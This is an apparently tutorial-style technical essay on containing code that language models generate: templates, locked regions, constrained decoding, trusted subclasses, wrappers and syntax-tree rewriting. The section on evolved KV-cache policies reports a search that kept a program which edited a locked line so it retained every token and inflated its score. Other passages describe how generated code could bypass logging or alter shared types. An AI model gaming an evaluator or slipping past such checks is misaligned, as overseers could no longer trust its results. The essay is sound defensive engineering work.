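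Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, used a base class in a similar pipeline. They trained an agent to play Craftax, a game of exploration, crafting and combat, while a language model wrote practice levels for it. Each level is a Python class that inherits from `BaseTask`. The model supplies a `generate_world` method that builds the starting map and a list of achievements the player must reach, such as collecting coal.

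The code describes `BaseTask` as abstract but does not use Python's mechanism for abstract methods. `BaseTask.generate_world` only raises an error, so a level that doesn't define its own version loads normally and fails when the game calls the method. The pipeline finds such faults by having the agent play each new level briefly. About 60% of the generated levels compile and pass this trial. The pipeline requests 12 levels for every 10 it needs and fills the remaining places with old levels rather than repairing the failed ones.

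The interface is most effective where it accepts data instead of code. A level changes the game's mechanics through twelve numbers, such as a multiplier for the damage that monsters do. The model can make zombies weaker, but no number makes them fly. The model also doesn't have to write the test for success, because `BaseTask` has a method that checks the player's achievements against the level's list. (Python would still let a generated level replace that method with its own.)

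None of this ensures that a level matches its description. A level meant to teach coal mining could surround the player with iron and still compile and run.

### Letting a program write the fixed parts

When Python rejects a class without `call`, the pipeline still has no service. The pipeline can avoid this failure by writing the line `def call(self, name, args):` itself and having the model write only the code beneath it. The name and parameters are then correct in all 300 files because the model doesn't write them.

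EnvScaler, the pipeline Song and colleagues used to generate 191 services, also builds its class files from pieces. The model first writes a service's data as class attributes. It then writes one method per request, about 19 for an average service, and a program merges the pieces into one file. The program then extracts every method's name and parameters from the finished file and turns them into the list of tools that agents can use.

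That list always has the right names and parameters because it comes from the code. But the model chose them, so one bank may have `withdraw` and another `make_withdrawal`. An agent can read the list and use either name, but a program that calls all 300 services the same way needs the names to match, so Rule 1 requires the developers to set them beforehand.

Methods written separately can conflict. The request for `withdraw` includes the service's rules, its attributes and a description of the operation, but not the code of `deposit`. If one method records amounts in cents and the other in dollars, each looks correct by itself, and only a test of the assembled service can reveal the mismatch.

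The pipeline also has to keep the model's text inside the intended method. Python uses indentation to tell where a method ends. If a reply returns to the outer indentation level and begins a new `def call(self, request):`, it defines the method a second time, and Python uses the later definition. A careful pipeline parses the reply and keeps only the requested statements. *LLM and SampleTrimmer*, a tutorial for the algorithm-search toolkit LLM4AD, shows a simple version, in which a function removes the model's opening remark and keeps the function body. Any explanation after the body is also kept and still has to be removed.

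Rule 8 is easier to enforce. The pipeline saves the model's reply only as `bank.py` and copies the types file from its own store into each service's folder. The model therefore cannot change that file while it generates code, which makes this part of the rule capability-bound. The bank might still change the types when it runs, because a line such as `shared_types.Error = dict` replaces a type in the running program's memory without changing the file on disk.

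### From short functions to marked regions

Several well-known pipelines search for better algorithms by having a language model change existing programs. They keep a collection of candidate programs, have the model change one, and run a scoring program that determines whether the new version stays.

Lou, Luo and Meng (2026), in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms*, describe how the part of the code that the model may change has grown. In FunSearch, it was a short Python function, which was enough to find new constructions for mathematical problems but too little to change an algorithm with several stages. AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole codebases, changing hundreds of lines across several files. OpenEvolve, an open-source program inspired by AlphaEvolve, starts from a file in which developers have marked the blocks that the model may change.

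Having the model write everything out again becomes wasteful with larger programs. According to the University of Virginia's *Module* on coding agents, AlphaEvolve's models instead propose pairs of old and new text. A program then finds the old text in the file and replaces it with the new text.

A file's *editable region* is the part that such edits may change. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* distinguishes a mutable block from the "immutable boilerplate" around it. In a Python file, the markers around a block are comments, which Python ignores. The text outside the block is therefore immutable only if the program that applies the edits prevents changes to it.

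### An edit outside the markers

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, found by accident that OpenEvolve did not refuse. They were looking for a way to save memory when a language model reads a long prompt. The model normally stores intermediate results for every token, and a short program decides which to throw away. One function in that program scores the tokens, and another, `select_tokens_to_keep`, keeps the k highest-scoring tokens, here about 17% of the total. Only the scoring code was between the markers.

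After 1,073 rounds of edits, the best program scored 90.7 out of 100 on a test of long prompts. By round 1,264, a new best program had reached 95.6, about the score that the model gets when it throws nothing away. The new program was in fact keeping every token. An edit had changed the last line of the locked function from

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

to

```python
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
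```

The function `argpartition` puts the k highest-scoring tokens at the end of a list, and `[-k:]` selects them. Without `[-k:]`, the program returns the whole list. The scoring program did not check how many tokens the program returned, so it ranked the faulty version first.

The same fault had appeared in earlier runs, when the model was allowed to edit the selecting function. Two programs scored 95.6 in those runs. With the missing piece restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0 on a harder setting. The later template locked the function, but the fault returned. Another edit in the later run cut a locked data type from 22 fields to 5, which rule 8 is supposed to prevent.

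In version 0.5.1 of OpenEvolve, which Poudel and colleagues used, the code that applied edits did not enforce the markers. According to one appendix of their paper, the default prompt never mentioned the markers, but according to another, the prompt asked for a change to the marked block. The model may have ignored an instruction or never received one. Either way, a check in the code that applied the edits would have blocked changes outside the marked block.

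A search like this is especially vulnerable because it keeps whatever scores highest, so a single bad edit among more than a thousand can displace the rest. The 300 services do not compete with each other, so a bad edit would affect only one of them, but nothing would draw attention to it.

Poudel and colleagues propose a fix of about ten lines that rejects any edit whose old text lies outside the markers. Alternatively, a pipeline can paste only the marked region of the model's version into a fresh copy of the original file. Both methods preserve the text outside the markers. The second may save an attempt that the first would waste, but the code it keeps may depend on something it discarded, such as an import that the model added at the top of the file, so the pipeline has to run the result again.

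Checking the finished file for a few expected features is weaker. Dubey, Rana and colleagues (2026), in *Improving VLMs on Scientific Chart Analysis via Autonomous Evolution*, used similar markers in a program that has a model answer questions about charts. Before each run, their pipeline checks that:

- the markers are present;
- the main function's signature is intact;
- the name of the model is unchanged;
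- the setting `do_sample=True`, which would make answers random, is absent;
- the file has valid syntax.

None of these five checks compares the locked text outside the markers with the original, so a file could pass them all even if an edit changed another line there. The first four are simple text tests, and a search for exactly `do_sample=True` would miss the same setting written with spaces around the equals sign. Comparing the locked text directly with the original would catch every change to it, without needing a list of things to look for.

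### Blocking tokens while the model writes

Templates fix the text around the model's code, but the model can still write anything inside its region. *Constrained decoding* restricts that text too, by blocking every token that would break a formal rule. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, describe the usual loop:

1. The model gives a probability for every token that could come next.
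2. A checker tests whether the text so far, with the candidate token added, still fits the rule.
3. The software sets the probability of every token that fails to zero. The record of allowed and blocked tokens is the *mask*.
4. The software divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. It draws the next token and returns to the first step.

Suppose the rule allows only methods named `reset`, `call` and `snapshot`, and the model has just written `def`. To keep the example small, treat each name as one token and ignore all but three candidates:

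| Candidate | Model's probability | Mask | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| `handle` | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| `call` | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 |
| `reset` | 0.15 | 1 | 0.375 |

Without the mask, the model would write `handle` 60% of the time. With the mask, it cannot write `handle` at all.

Princis, Sharma and David (2026), in *TreeCoder*, give the general formula. Let P(t | x) be the model's probability for token t after the text x. Let Φ(x∘t) be 1 if the text with t added fits the rule, and 0 if it does not. The new probability is:

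P′(t | x) = P(t | x) · Φ(x∘t) / Σₛ P(s | x) · Φ(x∘s)

The sum runs over all candidate tokens s. To apply several rules at once, the software multiplies their values of Φ, so a single zero blocks a token.

Developers need access to the model's probabilities to do this themselves, and hosted models often do not provide enough access. Maninger and colleagues could not apply their constraints to GPT-4o for this reason.

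### Stated rules and enforced rules

Princis and colleagues measured how often a model broke rules that were only in its prompt, and what happened when their software enforced those rules. They tested CodeLlama-7B, a small open model that is now old, on short Python exercises.

| Rule | Broken when only the prompt stated it | Exercises solved when the software enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| No added rule | – | 32.3% |
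| No comments | 4.1% | 32.8% |
| Valid syntax | 2.4% | 34.0% |
| Right function name and number of arguments | 1.9% | 36.1% |
| Valid types and syntax | 25.9% | 47.5% |
| Runs without errors | 39.6% | 47.1% |
| Passes the example tests | 55.6% | 60.0% |

Rules about the form of the code made the least difference, because the model rarely broke them. Enforcing the function name and number of arguments raised the share of solved exercises by 3.8 percentage points, but only 1.9% of programs had broken that rule, so some of the gain is probably chance.

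The rules with the largest effects require a program to run without errors or pass its example tests. The software can check this only once the program is complete, so it applies these rules to finished programs instead of blocking tokens. The example tests also count towards the final result, which accounts for part of the gain in the last row.

Simple constraints greatly helped models that ignored the requested form altogether. The prompt asked for code alone, but Mistral-7B kept mixing in explanations, and almost none of its replies were usable. When the software made every reply begin with `def` and blocked capital letters after the first line, the model solved 33.7% of the exercises. A syntax check alone did not help, because it usually detected an explanation only after it had begun.

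Maninger and colleagues tested constraints on a more complicated interface. Their models wrote JavaScript requests to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service publishes a specification that lists its valid addresses and the parameters for each address. A program translated the specifications into patterns that block invalid addresses and parameters. The patterns also stop the model from closing a list of parameters before it includes every required one.

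Constraints reduced the share of requests that used a nonexistent address from 31% to zero, averaged over the open models that could produce runnable code. Code Llama 70B, the best open model without constraints, went from 30% correct requests to 50% with them. The other half either did not run or did the wrong thing, even though the specification allowed every address and parameter in them. For example, the specification allows a request to delete a calendar event even when the task is to move it.

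Constraints can also cover *types*, the kinds of data that a variable may hold. After `balance: int =`, for example, a checker can block a quotation mark, which would begin a piece of text. Maninger and colleagues cite earlier work that built a programming language's type system into constrained decoding. In the exercises by Princis and colleagues, adding a type checker raised the share of solved tasks by 15 points, but it also raised the time per exercise from 2 to 27 seconds.

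A checker for unfinished code can also be imperfect. Princis and colleagues used an analyser for Rust, a language with strict rules about types and memory, to raise the share of programs that compile from 64% to 88%. The analyser gives little detail about incomplete functions, so their software closes open brackets and adds a placeholder before each check. This may be why 12% of the programs still failed to compile.

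### Distorted probabilities and dead ends

A mask allows any token that has a valid continuation, however improbable that continuation is under the model. Suppose a rule allows only two ways to report an error, `return self.error(...)` or a returned dictionary, which starts with `return {`. Without the mask, the model begins with `return self.` 90% of the time but continues with `error` in only 1% of those cases. It begins with `return {` the other 10% of the time and completes a valid dictionary in 90% of those cases.

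If the pipeline generated replies freely and kept the valid ones, their shares would be:

- `return self.error(...)`: 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, or 9% of valid replies
- `return {...}`: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.090, or 91% of valid replies

The mask allows both beginnings, so the model still writes `return self.` 90% of the time. The mask then forces it to write `error`, which has a very low probability under the model. If the class has no method called `error`, the code fits the rule but crashes.

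For the web requests, the average share of programs that ran fell from 92% without constraints to 81% with them, among models that could produce runnable code. Maninger and colleagues suggest that distorted probabilities may have caused this drop. On 28 tasks from real projects, 6 of 23 models wrote fewer correct requests with constraints than without.

One method, ASAp, reduces the distortion by generating repeatedly and lowering the probability of beginnings that rarely lead to valid endings. With the same set of rules, it solved 68.9% of the exercises by Princis and colleagues, compared with 60.7% for ordinary sampling, but took 84 seconds per exercise instead of 3.

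Generation can also reach a dead end, where no candidate token passes the check. This is more likely when the software saves time by testing only a few probable tokens. Princis and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for Python while the rule requires Java. Their software can go back to the start of the line and try again, or always include certain tokens, such as `def`, among the candidates. Generation can also stop at the `max_tokens` length limit in the middle of a function, which leaves an invalid program even though every token was allowed.

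Constraints can also slow generation. In a prototype by Maninger and colleagues, speed fell from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10. They note that faster implementations can compute much of the mask in advance and add almost no delay.

### What the form of the code leaves open

Many constraints use a grammar, a set of formal rules that determines which texts are valid. The usual kind, a context-free grammar, cannot express some requirements. For example, it can require a run of a's to be followed by the same number of b's, but it cannot also require the same number of c's after that. Princis and colleagues show that two grammars together can do this, with one comparing the a's and b's and the other comparing the b's and c's.

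Adding grammars does not help with rules about behaviour, such as rule 7's ban on negative balances. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack. A checker for rule 7 would therefore have to reject some correct bank programs or accept some faulty ones.

A template or grammar can partly enforce rule 2 by making `self.log.append((name, args))` the first line of `call`, so that the bank always logs before it acts. But if another method has replaced `self.log` with a new list, the entry goes to that list and the pipeline's log stays empty, even though the line is correct.

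A strict form can also exclude good code. The ban on capital letters that helped Mistral-7B rules out `True`, `False` and `None`, which Python programs often use, so the bank could not return `{"ok": True}`. Maninger and colleagues also allowed only one way to write a request, although the library accepts others and some models might do better with those.

But a narrower interface can also direct a model towards something useful. In the memory experiments, Poudel and colleagues offered the model 17 measurements of each token. The starting program used five simple ones, and in five runs of 500 rounds each, the model never tried the three that later proved best. The researchers then required the program to take the more informative measurements as inputs and let the model edit only the scoring formula. One run with this new template used one of the three best measurements and scored 90.1, compared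 with 73.4 for the first run. This single run tested both changes together, so it does not show which of them helped.

The developers have to choose the interface before they know everything the services will need. A calendar service needs the current time, but neither `reset(seed)` nor `call(name, args)` has an obvious place for it. The model may therefore write code that reads the computer's clock, and the same test can then give different results on Monday and Tuesday. If the developers notice this after generating 200 services, they can add a time parameter and regenerate them all, or keep the old interface and find another way to supply the time.

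## Why override a generated class instead of editing it?

When the developers regenerate 200 services to add a time parameter, the pipeline replaces all 200 files, including any that someone has corrected by hand. Suppose a developer had moved the logging line in `bank.py` above the withdrawal so that the bank followed rule 2. Regenerating the file would erase that fix, and the new version might again log after the withdrawal.

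*Overriding* a method means defining it again in a subclass, a class that inherits from the generated one. The subclass changes how the service behaves without changing the code the model wrote. Because the correction is in a separate file, the developers can regenerate `bank.py` without losing the correction.

### Edits that the next run overwrites

Programmers had this problem long before language models, with generators that use fixed rules to turn a description into code. In *Code Generators*, a newsgroup exchange from 1998, a developer who had written such tools for 15 years reported delivering the output unchanged about 80% of the time. The rest of the time it needed hand edits, which the developer had to reapply after each fix or improvement to the generator. Alexandrescu (2000), in *Pattern Hatching*, a magazine column written with John Vlissides, calls this the round-trip problem.

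A developer can save an edit as a patch, a record of which lines to change, and reapply it after the file is regenerated. This works if the generator writes the surrounding lines the same way every time, which a language model may not do.

Some teams avoid the problem by editing only the specification and having a model write the code from it. Böckeler (2025) calls this approach spec-as-source in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*. *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) places it at the far end of a scale that begins with writing code first and documenting it later. But the specification is part of the prompt, so a correction made there still depends on the model following it.

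### Four ways to combine generated and handwritten code

Vlissides described a different solution, which he called the *generation gap* pattern, in a 1998 book. According to a critical mailing-list post on *Pattern Hatching*, he had in mind user-interface design tools that generated C++ code but left some functions for a programmer to write by hand. His pattern puts the handwritten code in a subclass of the generated class. Martin Fowler explains in *Generation Gap*, a book chapter on O'Reilly's site, that the two are kept separate because anyone who edits generated code by hand can no longer regenerate it safely.

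Greifenberg, Hölldobler and colleagues (2015), in *Integration of Handwritten and Generated Object-Oriented Code*, compared eight ways to combine the two kinds of code. Four of them show the main options:

| Mechanism | Where the handwritten code goes | Separate files? | Can it replace generated behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation gap | in a subclass of the generated class | yes | yes |
| Delegation | in a helper object that the generated class calls | yes | no |
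| Partial classes | in a second file that the compiler merges with the generated one | yes | depends on the language |
| Protected regions | between markers in the generated file | no | no |

Protected regions look like the editable regions in the previous section, but here the markers surround the human's code. The generator copies the text between the markers before it writes a new version of the file, then uses each region's identifier to put the text back. If an identifier changes, the generator can lose the code. In some tools, developers also have to activate each region, which InfoQ notes is easy to forget.

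Delegation would not help much with rule 2. The developers could write a reliable logging helper, but the generated class would have to call it before acting, so the rule would still depend on the model. Python has no partial classes, so the generation gap is the only one of the four that lets the developers replace the faulty `call` without editing the model's file.

The drawback of overriding is that every generated class needs a handwritten partner, even if the partner adds nothing. Merks (2011), in *Working with generated code*, says that keeping generated code separate works well but doubles the number of implementation classes. Greifenberg and colleagues concluded that no mechanism is best for every project. They judged each one against five criteria drawn mostly from experience and did not measure lost edits or working time.

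In these older projects, the generated code was often the more dependable part. Alexandrescu considered it far less likely to contain flaws than new handwritten code, and Greifenberg and colleagues discuss how to stop handwritten classes from overriding it. With a language model, the developers trust their own class more than the generated one, so they need to stop the generated class from overriding theirs. They can do this by writing their class as a subclass of the generated one, so that their methods override the generated methods. An abstract base class wouldn't protect their code, because the generated class would inherit from it and could redefine its methods.

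### A trusted subclass for the bank

This class adds the log, the error form and a test of the balances to the bank from the first section:

```python
import copy
from bank import Service

class TrustedService(Service):
    def __init__(self, rng, log):
        self._trusted_log = log
        super().__init__(rng=rng, log=[])

    def call(self, name, args):
        self._trusted_log.append((name, copy.deepcopy(args)))
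        try:
            result = super().call(name, args)
        except Exception as error:
            return {"ok": False, "error": str(error)}
        if any(b < 0 for b in self.accounts.values()):
            return {"ok": False, "error": "negative balance"}
        return result
```

The generated class receives its own empty list for logging. If both classes wrote to the pipeline's log, a successful withdrawal would appear there twice and a refused one once, because the generated code logs only after a success. The trusted class stores a copy of the arguments so that the generated code cannot change the logged values later.

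Suppose an agent tries to withdraw 500 from Ana's 100:

1. Python looks for `call` in the object's *method resolution order*, the sequence of classes that it searches for a method. Here the order is `TrustedService`, `Service`, `object`, so it finds the trusted version first.
2. The trusted `call` writes the request to the log.
3. `super().call(name, args)` continues the search after `TrustedService` and runs the generated `call`.
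4. The generated `call` looks up `do_withdraw`, which only `Service` defines, and runs it.
5. `do_withdraw` raises a `ValueError`, which ends both generated methods.
6. The trusted `call` catches the exception and returns `{"ok": False, "error": "invalid amount"}`.

Rule 2 now holds for every request that enters through the trusted `call`, even if the model wrote its own logging badly. But the pipeline has to create a `TrustedService` each time, because requests to a plain `Service(...)` created elsewhere in the program bypass the log. Generated code could also empty `_trusted_log`, since the underscore marks the name as private only by convention. Preventing that requires isolation, which the next section covers.

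The subclass enforces rule 4 only in part. It converts ordinary exceptions, but if a generated method returns `None` or the text "insufficient funds", it passes that value on. A few more lines could check the form of each result. `except Exception` also doesn't catch the exception that `sys.exit()` raises to end a program, and an exception handler can't stop an endless loop.

Catching every exception can also hide faults. If the model misspells a variable in `do_close_account`, every attempt to close an account fails with what looks like a normal refusal. The developers should therefore log unexpected exceptions where they will see them.

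### Undoing a negative balance

The subclass detects a violation of rule 7 only after it has happened. Suppose the model adds transfers but forgets to check the sender's balance. Ben has 40 and sends 60 to Ana, which leaves him with −20 and her with 160. The subclass reports an error, but the money has already moved. If Ana then deposits 10, her balance rises to 170, but the subclass reports another error because Ben's balance is still −20.

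The trusted `call` therefore has to save the balances first and restore them after a failure:

```python
    def call(self, name, args):
        self._trusted_log.append((name, copy.deepcopy(args)))
        before = copy.deepcopy(self.accounts)
        try:
            result = super().call(name, args)
            if all(b >= 0 for b in self.accounts.values()):
                return result
            message = "negative balance"
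        except Exception as error:
            message = str(error)
        self.accounts = before
        return {"ok": False, "error": message}
```

This version also restores the balances after an exception. Without that step, a transfer to a misspelled account could deduct 30 from Ana's balance, fail to find the recipient and lose the money. Rules 4 and 7 would still hold, because no balance would be negative and the error would have the right form.

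The rollback restores only `accounts`. If the bank also keeps a list of past transfers, the cancelled transfer may stay on it. Copying every attribute of the service would fix that, but it would also copy the random generator. After a rollback, the service would draw from the copy instead of the generator that the pipeline supplied, which breaks rule 3. To decide what to restore, the developers need to know what the generated class stores.

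### Where the subclass breaks

A model might write transfers by reusing the bank's own `call`:

```python
    def do_transfer(self, source, target, amount):
        self.call("withdraw", {"account": source, "amount": amount})
        self.call("deposit", {"account": target, "amount": amount})
        return {"ok": True}
```

Here `self` is a `TrustedService`, so both inner calls go to the trusted version. According to the Python tutorial, a base-class method that calls another method of the same object may end up calling a subclass's override. One transfer therefore produces three log entries.

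*You should favor composition over inheritance in Java. Here's why* (Bloch, 2022) describes the same fault in a Java class that counts the elements added to a set. The class overrides both `add` and `addAll`. When a program adds three elements with `addAll`, the count rises by six, because Java's own `addAll` calls `add` for each element.

In the bank, the trusted subclass adds extra log entries and, more seriously, introduces a fault into transfers, which worked in the model's original class. Suppose Ana has 100, Ben has 40, and Ana tries to send Ben 500. The original class raises an exception when it refuses the withdrawal, so the deposit never runs. In the subclass, the inner `call` turns that exception into an error dictionary, which `do_transfer` ignores. The deposit then runs and Ben has 540, although Ana still has 100. The test for rule 7 passes because no balance is negative.

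The developers can fix this by setting a flag while a call is in progress. If the flag is already set, the trusted `call` passes the request straight to the generated version, which raises its exception as written. They have to clear the flag even when a call fails, or the service will stop logging.

Generated code can also bypass the trusted method. If the model adds a public method `run_batch` that calls `do_withdraw` directly, anyone who uses it skips the log and the balance test. A bank that deducts monthly fees inside `snapshot()` skips them too. Bloch describes real security holes of this kind in programs that overrode every method that could add an element to a collection, so that they could check each element first. When a later version of Java added another such method, unchecked elements could get in.

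Constructors can also cause errors. Bloch (2022), in *Design and document for inheritance—or else prohibit it. Here's how*, warns that a base-class constructor may call an overridden method before the subclass has set up what that method needs. For example, a generated constructor might open the first accounts through `self.call`. `TrustedService` stores its log before it runs the generated constructor, so the log is ready, but the balances may not exist yet because this bank creates `accounts` only in `reset`. With the rollback in place, any call before the first `reset` makes the trusted code itself raise an exception.

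### Why a model is harder to build on than a conventional generator

Conventional generators have some of these problems too, but their output is predictable. For example, *okapipy* generates Python client code for a web service from a formal description of that service. According to its *Code customization* page, developers can override every generated method. A rename in the description carries over to the generated code in a known way. If the operation `submit` becomes `confirm`, a type checker reports the broken reference in a handwritten override that still refers to `submit`.

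The earlier runs at temperature 0 showed that a language model can rename things even when its prompt hasn't changed. If the next bank stores its money in `balances` instead of `accounts`, `TrustedService` fails at its first call. That failure is easy to notice. Guarding against it with `getattr(self, "accounts", {})` is worse, because the test then finds no accounts and passes every time.

Changes in how methods call each other are harder to notice. One version of `do_transfer` may go through `self.call`, and the next may call `do_withdraw` directly. Both move the money correctly, but without the flag, the first produces three entries in the trusted log and the second produces one. Bloch says that a class meant for inheritance must document which of its own overridable methods it calls, and in what order. Developers can commit to keeping those calls the same for years, but a model writes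 a new class each time.

The trusted class should therefore depend only on names that the pipeline specifies in advance. Rules 2 and 4 require only `call`, so a single function can take any of the 300 generated classes and return a trusted subclass of it, which also avoids doubling the number of files. The pipeline also needs to specify the constructor's parameters, since rule 1 mentions only `reset` and `call`, and the next model may choose different parameters.

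Testing rule 7 takes more work, because a calendar has no balances and a shop may have several kinds. The developers could require every service that handles money to provide a `balances()` method. But the model would write that method, and the test would miss negative balances if the method reported them as zero.

### Holding the object instead of inheriting from it

Bloch recommends a different design, called a *wrapper*. The trusted class does not inherit from the generated one but holds an object of that class and passes requests on to it:

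```python
class Wrapper:
    def __init__(self, service, log):
        self._service, self._log = service, log

    def call(self, name, args):
        self._log.append((name, copy.deepcopy(args)))
        try:
            return self._service.call(name, args)
        except Exception as error:
            return {"ok": False, "error": str(error)}
```

The full class also needs `reset` and `snapshot`, which only forward the request. Inside the generated bank, `self` now refers to the bank, not the trusted object. A transfer that uses `self.call` therefore produces one log entry, and a refused withdrawal stops the transfer, as the generated code specifies.

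| Situation | Trusted subclass | Wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| The bank calls its own `call` | the trusted code runs again | the trusted code does not run again |
| The model adds a public method `run_batch` | callers can use it and bypass the log | callers cannot reach it through the wrapper |
| Both classes use the same attribute name | they overwrite each other's data | their data stay separate |
| The bank gives `self.call` to another object, which uses it later | the trusted code logs the call | the call bypasses the log |
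| The developers want to replace a step inside the bank | they can override its method | they cannot |

The fourth case is the wrapper's main weakness, which Bloch calls the SELF problem. A bank might register its `call` method with a simulated calendar to pay a standing order every month. The calendar would then call the bank directly, and the payments would never reach the trusted log.

Some generated classes cannot safely be inherited from. Protocol Buffers, a Google tool, generates classes for structured data, and its Python version creates their methods only when the program loads. *Protocol Buffer Basics* tells developers never to add behaviour by inheriting from these classes, because doing so breaks internal mechanisms, and recommends a wrapper instead.

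A wrapper is the better default for the simulated services. Rules 2 and 4 concern requests from outside, and the wrapper enforces them without depending on how the generated methods call each other. A subclass is worth the extra risk when the trusted code has to change something inside the service, such as a method that every balance change goes through.

### Tools that use these patterns

okapipy follows the generation gap pattern closely. It rewrites a folder of base classes on every run, creates a subclass for each main part of the service once, and never overwrites those subclasses. A developer who wants to count how often a program retrieves an order overrides `retrieve`, adds a line that increases a counter and calls the generated method through `super()`.

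Generated code sometimes creates objects itself, and it would normally use the base classes. okapipy therefore reads the class to use from a setting, which developers can point to their own subclass. The simulated services need something similar. If a generated shop imports `Service` from `bank.py` to take payments, it gets the untrusted bank. The pipeline could save the model's code as `bank_generated.py` and reserve `bank.py` for a file that exports only the trusted version.

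JHipster, a generator for web applications, supports both designs. *Combining generation and custom code*, a guide by the contributor tcharl, describes subclasses that the application uses in place of the generated classes, though this creates duplicate files. The guide recommends wrappers for adding or changing behaviour in a controlled way.

Both tools generate code by fixed rules. *Hybrid Code Generation* (Busch, 2026), a dissertation at TU Dortmund University, combines such a generator with a language model. In the main example, a user draws the screens of a small adventure game and the allowed moves between them, and a conventional generator turns the drawing into the basic program. The user then describes the rest in words, for instance that the player wins by bringing the king a present, and a language model writes the missing logic.

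The model fills in a form with fields such as the text of a button, and a template turns the answers into code. The basic program attaches a hidden label to every button so that a testing tool can click through the game and map its behaviour. Busch puts these labels in the conventional part because requirements in a prompt are only "soft". As with the log in rule 2, the developers need the labels in every game, whatever the model writes.

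This design makes overriding unnecessary. For the bank, the developers would write `call`, including the logging line, and the model would supply only the operations. The model could then vary only what the template leaves open, but a field that accepts arbitrary code would bring back much of the original risk. Busch demonstrates the method on an example but does not measure how many faults it prevents. The testing tool also works only with web pages.

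### When editing is good enough

Ed Merks, who leads the Eclipse Modeling Framework, a widely used code generator, argued against extending generated classes to keep developers' own code separate in a 2008 forum thread, *Extending/overriding the generated EMF model*. He wrote that users care whether the code works and prefer it to be as simple as possible. The framework marks each generated method with a tag, and a developer who removes the tag can edit the method without losing the change.

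According to tcharl, most JHipster users also generate their code once and then edit it freely. Merging a major upgrade into the edited code later can take days.

Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of overriding and editing, either for conventional generators or for language models, so the case for overriding rests on how the code works and on programmers' experience. A developer who generates one bank, reads it and never regenerates it can edit the file to move the logging line. With 300 services, someone would have to find and repair the faults in each file, and do it again after every new batch.

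## How is trusted code placed around the model's code?

A trusted subclass or wrapper controls only what passes through `call`. While the bank handles a withdrawal, its code can draw a random number from the wrong generator or open a file, and neither the request nor the result will show it. To enforce rules 3, 5 and 8, the pipeline also needs trusted code before, inside and after the generated code, and in the folder where the files are.

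### Before, inside and after the generated code

The function `run` loads a generated service and sends it a list of requests. Its argument `source` is the text of `bank.py`.

```python
import ast
import random
import shared_types

class UseSuppliedRng(ast.NodeTransformer):
    def visit_Name(self, node):
        if node.id == "random":
            node.id = "PIPELINE_RNG"
        return node

def refuse(*args, **kwargs):
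    raise PermissionError("rule 5: no files")

def run(source, seed, log, requests):
    # before: the prologue
    rng = random.Random(seed)
    names = {"PIPELINE_RNG": rng, "open": refuse}
    types_before = dict(vars(shared_types))

    # inside: rewrite the code, then load it
    tree = UseSuppliedRng().visit(ast.parse(source))
    exec(compile(tree, "bank.py", "exec"), names)

    # after: the epilogue
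    service = names["Service"](rng, log)
    service.reset(seed)
    results = [service.call(name, args) for name, args in requests]
    if dict(vars(shared_types)) != types_before:
        raise RuntimeError("rule 8: the shared types changed")
    return results
```

The *prologue* is trusted code that runs first and sets up what the generated code needs. Here it creates the random generator and fills `names`, the dictionary in which Python will look up the service's global names. It could also supply imports that the model left out. `names` maps `open` to `refuse`, which Python finds before the built-in function, so a shop that tries to save a receipt gets an error. The scan for networking libraries in the first section missed `open`. This guard catches it, but only in the service's own code, because libraries the shop imports still use the real `open`.

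For rule 3, calling `random.seed(seed)` in the prologue would make a stray `random.choice(items)` give the same result in every fresh run, but not in every experiment within a run. `reset(seed)` restarts only the supplied generator, so a second experiment in the same process would continue the shared generator from where the first one stopped, and the two experiments would differ.

The pipeline therefore rewrites the code. Python turns a program into a *syntax tree*, whose nodes are the program's parts, such as names, calls and function definitions. The `ast` module lets another program change the tree before Python runs it. `UseSuppliedRng` replaces the name `random` with `PIPELINE_RNG`, so `random.choice(items)` becomes `PIPELINE_RNG.choice(items)` and the model's habit of calling `random` no longer matters. The file on disk stays the same. But if the model writes `from random import choice`,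 later calls contain only the name `choice`, so this short class misses them. A complete version has to handle that form or reject it.

Rewriting can also insert lines. For rule 7, the pipeline could add a test after each statement that lowers a balance:

```python
self.accounts[source] -= amount
if self.accounts[source] < 0:               # the pipeline adds
    raise ValueError("negative balance")    # these two lines
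```

When Ben sends Ana more than he has, this stops the transfer before Ana receives the money. The trusted subclass found the negative balance only after the whole transfer. This also covers `run_batch`, the method that bypassed the subclass. Ben's balance is already negative when the error occurs, so the pipeline still needs the rollback. An `assert` statement would be shorter, but Python skips assertions in optimised mode. Recognising which statements change a balance is harder, because the next model's code may store the money under another name.

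The *epilogue* runs after the generated code has loaded. An epilogue that calls that code and checks the results is usually known as a test driver. This one also compares the shared types with the copy from the prologue. The comparison detects a replaced type, such as `shared_types.Error = dict`, but would miss a change inside a type, such as a new default value.

### STELP: translating a program before running it

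The bank Capital One has a system that takes rewriting much further. Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *STELP*, describe how it handles a generated Python program:

1. It parses the program into a syntax tree.
2. It compares the tree with a list of constructs, functions and packages that the developers allow, and blocks anything else.
3. It goes through the tree node by node and has a trusted function carry out each step. For `x = 1 + 3`, that means evaluating the sum and then storing the result.
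4. It sends calls to outside tools through a proxy, a separate service that runs them in isolation. A time limit and automatic retries apply to each call.
5. If the program fails, a language model turns the error into advice for the model that wrote the program.

STELP's second step lists what is allowed, while the import scan for rule 5 listed what was forbidden. If the developers forget to list something, STELP blocks it but the scan lets it through.

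To test safety, the researchers took 164 harmless short programs and had a model plant faults in copies of them, such as endless loops or attempts to read system files. After people checked the results, 470 unsafe programs remained. STELP blocked all 470 and allowed 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta that looks for known patterns, blocked 68% and allowed 93%.

These figures overstate how well STELP works, because the researchers wrote its list to permit what those harmless programs needed. Most of the unsafe programs failed because they called a function or imported a package that was not on the list. A short list works very well when the developers know what the code will need. Three hundred different services would need a longer list, which would let more unsafe code through.

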